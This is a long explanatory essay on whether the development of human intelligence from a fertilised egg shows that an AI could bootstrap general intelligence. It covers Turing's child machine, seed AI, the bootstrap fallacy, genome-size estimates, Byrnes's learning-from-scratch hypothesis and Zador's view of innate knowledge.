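# Does biological intelligence show that an AI could bootstrap its own general intelligence?

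## The argument from biology and the three claims it could support

Every human adult began as a single fertilised egg with no neurons and under a gigabyte of genetic information. Twenty-five years later, that person may be working on quantum mechanics, which none of their ancestors before the twentieth century had met or needed. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as an existence proof, an actual case that shows something is possible. They reason that if a physical system can get from egg to physicist with no designer, an artificial system could also start simple and build its own general intelligence. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, how people learn so quickly and robustly and how researchers might get machines to do the same. Sutskever thought there was probably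 a way, and called the human case "a proof that it can be done".

In this debate, bootstrapping means reaching high capability from a much simpler start, mainly through the system's own development and learning. The seed is everything the system has before it starts learning, such as a genome or a program with untrained weights.

### Evolution, development, learning and culture

Four processes led from the first living cells to a physicist. The slowest is evolution, in which genomes mutate at random and variants spread if they help their bearers leave more offspring. Development turns one egg into a body as cells divide, specialise and move, and some of them become neurons that connect into a brain. Lifetime learning changes that brain as the person sees and does things. Culture is the stock of language, tools and methods that people learn from each other and add to. Even the dinner fork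 was developed through a succession of worse forks. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a population of individuals with rather weak intelligence can, over many generations, produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

Much of this can be sorted into two loops. The outer loop is the slow search that shapes a learner, and the inner loop is the learner's own learning within one lifetime or training run. In biology, the outer loop is evolution. An organism grows, learns, and either reproduces or doesn't. If it reproduces, it passes on its genes, but what it learned does not get into them. In AI, engineers run the outer loop. They choose an architecture and a learning rule, train a system, look at the result and change the design. Culture fits neither loop well, because it builds up over generations but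 each person has to learn it.

### The argument and where people dispute it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are general-purpose learners: they can acquire skills across many domains, including domains that their ancestors never met.
2. Each human arises from a simple seed by physical processes, without a designer.
3. An artificial system could reproduce whatever in those processes matters for the result.
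4. So artificial bootstrapping to general intelligence is possible in principle.

"In principle" means that no law of physics, logic or computation rules it out, no matter what resources it would take or when it would happen. A machine that needed ten thousand years and a continent's electricity would still satisfy the conclusion.

The five main views of where the bootstrapping happens disagree about these premises. People who locate it in the learning brain accept all three, and take the small genome as evidence that the seed is simple. Others object to the word "simple" because they think the genome supplies much of the intelligence itself, so that a newborn already has much of it. Those who locate the bootstrapping in evolution object that the second premise starts at the egg, which took billions of years of search to produce. Supporters of the cultural view question the first premise,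 since the general-purpose learner may be a society rather than a person. Those who hold that living bodies differ from machines in some way that matters dispute the third premise.

The third premise is also vague, because "whatever matters" could mean anything from a learning rule that fits on a page to the chemistry of every neuron. Sutskever himself said that human neurons might do more computing than researchers think and that, if so, things might be more difficult. Until someone specifies what matters, the premise is hard to refute and gives an engineer little to work with.

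A more basic objection to the first premise is that general intelligence does not exist. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said this on a podcast in December 2025 and called human generality an illusion (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He and three co-authors soon made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, and that people mistake their own range for the full range because they can't perceive their blind spots. Their main example is chess. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, but they argue that he is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

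Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and that such an architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought the chess example supported his view, since brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

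Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple counting supports this. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs must cover 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. It may assign either answer to each, so there are 2^1024 such rules. With fifty inputs, writing down an arbitrary rule takes 2^50 bits, or about 10^15, which is the highest estimate of the brain's storage capacity that Alan Turing (1950) cited.

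But the same calculation rules out universal learning for any finite machine. The argument from biology requires only that people can acquire skills in many domains, including some new to the species, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. Their objection does limit what the argument can show. If human learning has a bounded range, the human case shows that a machine could have a similar range, but not whether it could have a wider one.

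*Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* credits cognitive psychologists such as Steven Pinker with the puzzle of how hunter-gatherer brains came to be capable of calculus. Sutskever argues that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build in helpful assumptions for old skills such as vision and locomotion, but that mathematics and coding are too recent for that. He infers that if people learn these well too, they must simply have better learning machinery. *Homo methodologicus* instead says that the reasoning people evolved for lunar calendars and food planning, and the abstraction they evolved for stone tools, also serve for calculus. People learn calculus on either account, so the first premise stands. The accounts differ on how much special structure the seed has to contain, and the recency of mathematics can't settle that, because reusing old abilities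 would look the same from outside as having better learning machinery.

### Three claims of different strength

Even someone who accepts every premise has to ask what follows, because the argument could support any of three claims:

- The weak claim is that some artificial system could have general intelligence.
- The middle claim is that an artificial seed much simpler than an adult mind could reach general intelligence by developing and learning in a suitable world.
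- The strong claim is that such a system could go on improving its own learning machinery with no fixed ceiling.

Evidence for the weak claim can have no bearing on the middle claim. Turing worked out what it would take to write an adult mind by hand. He guessed that about 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough to play his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could do the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (At 365 days a year, that comes to about 1.1 billion digits.) If a team had done this and it had worked, they would have proved the weak claim but learned nothing about the middle one, because their program would have started with an adult's abilities.

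Humans themselves show the gap between the middle claim and the strong claim. Children get from a seed to general intelligence, but no human has redesigned the human brain. Writing, schools and the experimental method have made people better learners by giving the brain more to work with, while the brain itself has stayed much the same. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) calls this kind of process weakly self-improving. An improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing pool of material, and growth speeds up because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire. He puts hominid evolution in the same class, with natural selection as the constant improver and genes as the pool. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains would also make the improver itself better. Yudkowsky wrote that the full form of this has "no analogue in nature".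 He thought that machines might still manage it, but he based this on the ways a program can inspect and rewrite its own code, not on how an egg develops into a person.

Turing noticed a related puzzle. A machine's rules must change for it to learn, yet a complete description of how it will react, whatever its history, can't change. His solution was that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules while the basic ones stay fixed, and he suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution. The middle claim requires only this kind of learning. The strong claim requires a system to keep changing its basic rules too, and to become a better learner with each change.

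### From the child machine to the bootstrap fallacy

Turing wanted a quicker method than writing an adult mind by hand, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. This is an early version of the middle claim. Its main assumption is that the child's brain contains little mechanism, which Turing introduced with the word "presumably" and did not support with evidence.

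Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to the hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the experimenter would be faster than evolution, since a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a fix instead of waiting for a random mutation. Turing's scheme therefore has an intelligent designer in its outer loop, and the egg had no such designer. If the scheme succeeded, it would support the middle claim without repeating what biology did.

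Turing had also tried the teaching, on a small scale, with a machine that responded to punishment and reward signals. Punishment made the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward made it more likely. He taught it a few things, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. He pointed out that such signals carry little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. He left open how much to build in at the start. One might make the child machine as simple as possible, or give it a complete system of logical inference. The idea of a child machine is still current. Sutskever told Patel that he imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little and goes out to learn programming or medicine.

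Five years after Turing's paper, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) included self-improvement in the founding plan of AI research, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They based the plan on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If true, the conjecture would establish the third premise, at least for anyone who thinks that simulating intelligence is enough to have it. Self-improvement was the fifth of their seven topics. In a three-sentence entry, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some existing schemes for this deserved study.

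The strong claim was also in print by the mid-1960s. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine starts above the human level, so he assumes the general intelligence that the example of the egg is supposed to explain.

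Yudkowsky calls such a system seed AI, meaning an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The name could be confused with the seed in the biological argument, but Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI does not bootstrap from an unintelligent core. Programmers would first have to build a working but weak general intelligence out of many interdependent parts, and they would still do most of the improving for a long time afterwards. He described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

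Sceptics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the bootstrap fallacy. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science for the view that the whole idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine is a mistake. This view was based on half a century of attempts to build learning systems that would improve themselves. Those systems, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Hall observed that programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area fixed in advance, and that the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Yampolskiy illustrates how self-improvement can stall with a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero.

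Hall accepted that the dictum was true of many particular machines and asked whether it holds for all possible ones. He borrowed an idea from the theory of computation to make the question precise. Theorists call a computer universal if it can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and every computer above a certain level of capability is universal. Hall used "universality" for a hypothetical counterpart in learning, a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Turing had considered a similar idea when he compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if the pile is above it. He thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He admitted that the comparison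 was not a convincing argument.

Hall explains that a system able to build its own equal has not necessarily reached universality. Suppose that humans can eventually create an AI exactly as capable as themselves, which can then create another at the same level, and so on. If the humans have capability *c*, every later generation also has capability *c*. Unlimited improvement requires each generation to beat the last, and even that is not enough, because gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Yampolskiy notes that the philosopher David Chalmers gets from slight improvements to superintelligence by assuming that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design the next generation. Hall estimated that ten years of cheaper hardware would let a human-level AI read a book in a second, but a faster machine of the same kind may only reach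 the same limit sooner.

Hall notes, against universality, that no single animal is known to have it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI, and humans also learn in phases and then level off. Any usable learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what can be learned. Hall's evidence for universality comes from biology. Cells reproduce themselves, though an engineer might have concluded that self-reproduction was impossible because no existing manufacturing system could do it. Evolution also searches and then builds on what it finds, so by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, though he could not say what it was.

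These cases count against the bootstrap fallacy as a general law, but they are weaker evidence about a single mind. A cell that copies itself makes another cell, which is the flat series again. Evolution is an outer loop, so its success doesn't settle what one learner could do to its own machinery. Hall put most weight on the scientific community, and concluded that universality is possible but that the average individual mind may fall just short of it.

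The critics' charge, as worded, counts only against the strong claim, because a child who grows up and levels off has still become a general-purpose learner. But the programs that prompted the charge had stalled far below a child's level, which in 2007 was some evidence against the middle claim as well.

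## The view that a small genome specifies a general learner

Turing had no evidence for his guess that a child's brain contains little mechanism, but some researchers now think the human genome provides it. They argue that the genome is far too small to hold the contents of an adult mind, so it must hold instructions for building a general-purpose learner, which then gets those contents from experience. If they are right, the seed of human intelligence is fairly simple, and an artificial seed could be simple too.

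Jacob Cannell put this view boldly in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He thinks the genome specifies only a simple architecture and some simple learning algorithms, and that new abilities appear as such a brain gets bigger. In his account, a mouse's brain has all the main components of a human one, on a much smaller scale. He contrasted this with evolved modularity, the theory, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists of many separate tools that evolved for separate jobs.

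Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, agrees with Cannell about most of the brain but thinks the remaining parts are mostly innate and supply drives, reflexes and rewards. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, emphasizes the rewards even more. The summary of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, describes the brain's "secret sauce" as its reward functions, not its architecture. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens to a learner, so that the learner learns to repeat what scores well.

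### The size of the genome and the size of the wiring

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each one takes two bits, and the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log2(86 × 10^9), or about 36 bits. A list that went through the neurons in order and named the partner at every synapse would therefore need 3.6 × 10^15 bits. This is 450 terabytes, or about 580,000 times the size of the genome.

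A more compact list could use shorter names, because many neurons connect mainly to cells nearby. But even at one bit per synapse, it would fill 16,000 genomes and still not record how strong each synapse is. Michael Nielsen includes the strengths in an appendix to his online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He allows ten numbers for each connection and gets about 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times what he calls the genetic description. His genetic description covers only the estimated difference between human and chimpanzee brains, so that ratio is too high here. Dividing by the whole genome gives about 11 million.

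On any of these figures, the genome can't list the brain's wiring. It has to contain rules that produce the wiring, but those rules could work through growth as well as learning. A rule that every neuron connects to its left-hand neighbour would fit in one sentence and fix billions of connections before birth. The genome could therefore supply a lot of innate skill if the wiring behind it is regular enough to compress, and experiments on the genomic bottleneck have tested how far such compression can go. The genome also has plenty of room for such rules. Nielsen estimates that English text carries about one bit per letter, and at that rate 775 megabytes could hold about 1,500 King James Bibles.

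A small genome also doesn't show that the learning rule is easy to find. A ten-kilobyte program is one of 2^80,000 possible strings of that length. A general method called Levin search runs every possible program, starting with the shortest, until one gives the right output. In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) writes that this method takes a lot of computation and is rarely applicable in practice, even though he believes the algorithm for general intelligence is simple.

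### The 11-kilobyte estimate

Franz bases this belief partly on a calculation that Berglas published in 2008. Berglas wanted to know how much genetic information separates humans from chimpanzees in matters of intelligence. He started from 715 megabytes (3 billion base pairs, with a megabyte counted as 1,024² bytes). About 1.5% of the DNA encodes genes, perhaps 10% of that has to do with intelligence, and about 1% of the gene-encoding DNA differs between the two species:

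715 MB × 0.015 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 11 kilobytes

Franz grants that Berglas may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, "but hardly more", and concludes that the algorithm must be simple compared with modern software.

The first factor is the most doubtful. Berglas counts only the 1.5% of DNA that encodes genes, which leaves out the stretches that control when and where genes are active. Geneticists have identified about 2,700 regions that changed unusually fast in the human lineage. Most of them lie outside genes, and at least 250 seem to work as switches in the developing brain. Berglas himself put the difference outside genes at 5%, which comes to about 35 megabytes. Nielsen gets a similar total from the roughly 125 million base pairs at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ, which amount to 250 million bits, or 31 megabytes. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns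 the brain, which would be about 1,400 times Berglas's figure. Much of the differing DNA may do nothing, so Nielsen's number could be far too high, as he says. But Berglas's figure could easily be off by more than Franz allows.

The 10% is a guess, which Berglas introduced with the word "say". His calculation also leaves out the bits needed to record where each change goes. Specifying one position among 3 billion takes about 32 bits, but he counts only two bits for each changed letter. Sorting the list of changes would reduce the number of bits needed for positions, but not to zero.

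Even an accurate figure for the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes would not give the size of a seed. Eleven kilobytes would cover only the changes to a chimpanzee genome, which already specifies a capable learner. An engineer starting from nothing would also need the equivalent of that genome. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part that differs, though he accepts that the key might lie in what the two species share.

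Small genetic changes can have large effects on a learner that already exists. The human version of the protein FOXP2 differs from the chimpanzee version by only two amino acids. When researchers gave mice a humanised version of the gene, the mice learned faster, and certain neurons in the striatum, a brain region, grew longer branches and had more adaptable synapses. This fits the idea that evolution improved human intelligence partly by tuning existing learning machinery, but it doesn't show how complicated that machinery already was.

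### Whether the genome counts as the whole seed

A common objection to all these figures is that a genome does nothing by itself. DNA becomes a person only inside an egg cell, which already contains the machinery for reading it, and the egg develops only inside a womb. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used the size of the genome, which he put at about 50 megabytes compressed, to limit how much code a simulated brain would need. The biologist PZ Myers raised a version of this objection because he thought the chemistry between DNA and brain was far too messy for that. Another sceptic suggested that, if the genome was so small, most of the brain's complexity might come from the womb.

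Byrnes replies that the genome also specifies the machinery in the cell and the womb. A mother's body built both from her own genome, which is almost the same as her child's, so treating the egg as a separate store of information would count the same instructions twice. Cells also pass on chemical marks that affect how they use their DNA. Byrnes thinks these carry much less design information than the DNA, though he says he welcomes correction.

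He is probably right about the amount of inherited information. An egg contains some structure that no gene encodes, since every cell comes from an earlier cell. Even if that structure doubled the inherited information, a full list of the wiring would still be 290,000 times too big to fit.

The objection is stronger as a point about engineering, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A genome relies on physics and chemistry to fold proteins, and it doesn't have to encode their laws. A programmer who wanted to grow a simulated person from the same genome would have to write the chemistry too. The basic laws are short, but applying them to a whole embryo might take an impractical amount of computing. So 775 megabytes is a reasonable upper limit on what a person inherits through DNA, but not on the code an artificial version would need. An engineer might avoid the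 chemistry by writing the learning rule directly, but nobody knows how long that program would be. It would also need something to learn from, as a human child has teachers and other people to imitate.

### Learning from scratch

In a series of posts called *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Byrnes describes in detail which parts of the brain he thinks are the learner. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only after it has learned something. A neural network that starts with random weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. Byrnes also compares these brain parts to memory, which is very useful, but not to an animal that has no past to recall yet.

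Byrnes believes that three large structures learn from scratch: the cortex (the brain's outer layer, in which he includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. He calls these structures, together with some smaller areas, the Learning Subsystem, and estimates that it makes up over 90% of the brain. He used to say 96%, but lowered the figure in 2024 after deciding that he had claimed too much about two other regions, the thalamus and the pallidum.

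This is not a blank slate, because Byrnes thinks that a great deal in these structures is innate:

- learning algorithms, the rules that decide when and how connections change;
- inference algorithms, the rules that turn what the structure has learned so far into signals now;
- the architecture, or large-scale wiring between areas and to the rest of the brain;
- hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast an area learns and at what age it learns best.

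Learning from scratch can produce behaviour that most people would call instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no recipe for singing one. The bird could practise by trial and error until its brainstem recognised its own song as good, without ever hearing another bird. He also distinguishes learning from scratch from the brain's general ability to change. For example, rats have a neural connection that strengthens each time they win a fight and makes them more aggressive. This connection stores something like a score in a fixed circuit, and making the circuit bigger wouldn't let it learn anything else.

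The definition is loose enough that the hypothesis could be true even if the seed were very complicated. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count, although he doesn't expect to find that. In the comments, a reader with a background in cognitive science raised a more awkward case, in which a learning rule sets all the connections to suitable adult values as its first step, leaving hardly any learning to do. The genome is too small to hold a complete set of adult values, but it could hold a rule that partly does this. So to argue for a simple seed, Byrnes also needs evidence that the learning rules are few and general.

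His one argument for this that doesn't depend on anatomy starts, like Sutskever's, from how recent subjects such as modern science are. He suggests that a learner able to cope with such novelty might rely on a few regularities: patterns tend to recur, they are often localised in time and space, and things are often made of other things. He can see how an algorithm built on such principles might eventually invent quantum mechanics, but not how a mass of special-purpose tricks could. The argument is plausible, but it is based on what he finds imaginable.

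### The Steering Subsystem

Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) compares it to the part of a tax program that specifies which form each state requires. The Steering Subsystem contains many specific rules, such as which muscles to contract to vomit, or what to do when the body is cold. Some of these rules need no learning. Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird of prey, and connects directly to a circuit that makes them run.

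This would explain why the brain processes visual input twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the brainstem. The visual cortex may well learn to detect expanding dark shapes, but which of its neurons will do so isn't fixed in advance. The genome therefore can't specify a connection from those neurons to an escape circuit, so it has to specify a separate detector.

The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals largely explain why humans and squirrels learn such different things with broadly similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status. A separate problem is how such rewards become attached to concepts the cortex has learned, such as money or debt.

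The division matters for the middle claim because the rewards are part of the seed. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the possibility that evolution built specific scoring rules to train different parts of the cortex. If intelligence depends on many of these rules, as Marblestone's emphasis on rewards suggests, an engineer who copied the cortex's learning algorithm exactly would still have only part of the seed.

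Byrnes thinks most of the collection is unnecessary for intelligence. He has known some high-functioning sociopaths who seemed to lack normal social instincts but understood the world well, and he infers that general intelligence doesn't need those instincts. But he expects an artificial learner to need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a drive that points it towards people, language or technology. Without such a drive, he says, it might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have a similar mechanism in the brainstem that draws their attention to faces.

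### Evidence from the cortex

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. It would make the learner's initial design much simpler, and it also supports the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If adult cortex uses one algorithm for vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, the differences between areas must come mainly from the input each area receives and what it learns. The same happens with the transformer, a type of neural network that can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements depending on its training.

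The cortex does vary between areas. Some have three layers of cells and others six or more, and they also differ in thickness, neuron shape and long-range connections. One 2016 study distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes regards these as variations on one algorithm, like different settings of the same program. He points out that three-layered and six-layered cortex shade gradually into each other, whereas nobody could turn a sorting program into an unrelated program through small changes that each left something useful.

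Nielsen describes evidence against this view. Music, dance, pronouns and swear words occur in all cultures, and many abilities depend on brain areas that are in similar places in everyone. Damage to particular areas can cause very specific problems, such as an inability to recognise faces. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, concluded that intelligence comes from a huge variety of mechanisms and not from any single principle. But a single algorithm could produce much the same evidence. If innate wiring carries signals from the eyes to the same brain area in everyone, everyone will learn to process vision there, and damage to that area will harm sight. Byrnes notes that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, which is easier to explain if other areas can learn the same job.

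An experiment on ferrets tested this more directly. In April 2000, Mriganka Sur's team reported in *Nature* that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The visual cortex contains columns of neurons that each respond to edges at a particular angle, arranged in an orderly map. In the rewired ferrets, such columns and a map began to appear in the auditory cortex. The researchers then trained the animals to respond differently to lights from different directions, and the results suggested that they could see in a basic way with their auditory cortex.

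The result is hard to explain if the auditory cortex contains only innate machinery for sound. However, Nielsen says the tests measured only very crude aspects of vision, and the new map was messier than a normal one. The visual cortex may have some innate advantage for vision that the auditory cortex lacks. Seeing and hearing are also similar problems, so the experiment can't show whether the same cortex could learn language or planning.

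Other findings suggest that the visual cortex has structure before an animal sees anything. The reader who questioned Byrnes's definition pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers kept shut from the start. Species whose ancestors separated as much as 64 million years ago also have similar maps in their cortex. Evolution seems to provide some of the structure that Byrnes attributes to learning.

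Byrnes answered by asking about retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. He thinks the cortex may learn from them as if they were sights. His critic agreed that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex badly. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less orderly have abnormal visual responses and fail to follow moving stripes. This suggests that activity helps shape the cortex before birth or eye-opening. If so, the body generates the training data, and the genome helps determine what the data look like. The cortex may be learning from scratch in Byrnes's sense while evolution still controls much of what it learns first. Byrnes's critic doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between setting up the brain and refining it, because the two happen at the same time.

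### Evidence from newborns and single cells

If Byrnes is right, anything useful a newborn does without having learned it must come from the brainstem or hypothalamus. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. They also argue that child development researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

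Byrnes admits that this evidence is difficult to use. Two well-known books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but researchers have disputed this for decades, and newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real ability may not be innate, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and learning could begin in the womb. Researchers also have to find out which part of the brain is responsible, which is hard to do in a baby.

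Byrnes also argues from connections that seem random. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. He thinks the genome is too small to dictate exactly which nearby signals each cell receives. In fruit flies, cells that seem to do a similar job have different connections even in genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is random, the genome can't specify in advance how the neurons that receive the mixed signals should use them, so those neurons have to learn. This is a good argument for the cerebellum and the fly, but a weaker one for the cortex, where Byrnes's critic said connections between layers are not random, at least by the time researchers have looked at them.

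Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, offer a different kind of evidence. Biologists recently mapped the cells of the whole mouse brain by measuring which genes each cell uses, and found thousands of types. The greatest variety was deep in the brain, in places like the brainstem and hypothalamus, although one neuroscientist had estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist mostly of the same few types repeated many times. Across regions, the number of types grows slowly with the number of neurons in these learning areas and quickly in the steering areas.

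Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. A general learner can grow by adding copies of the same parts, while every new reflex or drive may need parts of its own. This would help explain how the hominin cortex could grow to twice the size of the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. The growth mainly required the cells that produce cortex to divide more, and did not require many new cell types.

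Chen and Macosko's interpretation of the cell maps is not independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the subsystem idea and for helping during the writing. The maps are independent of him, because they come from several earlier studies. Chen and Macosko's paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. A small number of cell types also doesn't prove that the wiring is general, because evolution might have built very different circuits from the same few types, as engineers do with components.

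Like the cell maps, brain proportions across species support this view. Byrnes compares how much of the brain is telencephalon, a division that consists mostly of cortex and striatum. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. More flexible animals tend to have a larger share of this learning machinery. But chimpanzees are only two points above some parrots and eight points below humans, so the share can't by itself explain why only humans do physics.

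### Chicks and vision transformers

A group led by Justin Wood has compared newborn animals with artificial learners that received similar experience. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) describes one such comparison. The researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers containing a single object, and the chicks learned to recognise it from angles they had not seen before. The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what an animal moving around inside would see. They used these images to train vision transformers, which are transformers that process pictures. The networks received no labels and learned by treating views close together in time as related. They could then recognise objects from new angles too.

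A vision transformer has very little innate knowledge about objects, so the experiment shows that a fairly general learner can acquire this skill from the limited views available to a chick. This weakens the argument that newborns must inherit the skill because they see too little to learn it, but it doesn't show that chicks learn this way. The tests also differed. The researchers had to train a simple classifier to read the answer from the network, while the chicks showed what they recognised by moving towards it, because newly hatched chicks have an innate drive to stay close to the first object they see. That drive fits Byrnes's division of labour well, but the network had no such drive, so the comparison tests only the learning half of his theory.

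### How other researchers see it

Byrnes isn't sure how mainstream his hypothesis is. He says most neuroscientists have never explicitly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked an experienced researcher for an up-to-date review of the evidence, the researcher recommended a 25-year-old book. He expects support from people who model the brain with neural networks, such as Randall O'Reilly, who has said that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and from anyone who thinks evolution trained the cortex in advance.

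His confidence comes mostly from years of using the hypothesis to explain facts about the brain and psychology. He thinks he would soon have reached a dead end if it were wrong, but he kept finding explanations he considered elegant. Other people have less reason to be impressed, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

Nobody has yet written down the algorithm that the cortex is supposed to run. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and simulations based on them have nothing like the abilities of a real cortex. Byrnes thinks scientists might understand the learning parts well enough to copy them within five years, or that it might take a hundred. Nielsen also favours the idea of a simple algorithm, but doubts that anyone will ever get artificial intelligence from a program of a thousand lines or fewer. He recalls the mathematician Jack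 Schwartz saying at a debate in the 1980s that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

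## The view that the genome supplies much of the intelligence itself

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agrees with Byrnes that the genome is far too small to list the brain's wiring, but he thinks a newborn animal already has much of what it needs. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, rather than from clever learning algorithms, and is stored in the genome in compressed form. If he is right, a newborn brain is a poor example of bootstrapping from little, because most of the learning happened before the animal existed.

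### Too little time to learn

Zador started from the amount of data that artificial networks needed. In supervised learning, a network trains on examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph tagged "giraffe". One system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect that many answers. Nobody labels most of what a child sees.

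LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, concluded that children must rely mainly on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels. Zador accepted that a child takes in a lot of unlabelled data and that no known theorem rules out a powerful algorithm for using it. But many animals have much less time to learn. Young squirrels can leap between trees after a few months, foals walk on the day they are born, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Zador doubted that even the cleverest unsupervised algorithm could work that fast.

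His best example in mammals is burrowing. Some species of deer mice dig much longer and more complicated tunnels than closely related species do. When researchers gave young mice of one species to foster mothers of another, the mice grew up to dig like their biological parents. This shows that the difference between the species is inherited, though not necessarily the whole skill. A mouse might inherit only a liking for long tunnels and learn how to dig them, much as Byrnes's imaginary bird learns a song that its brainstem can recognise.

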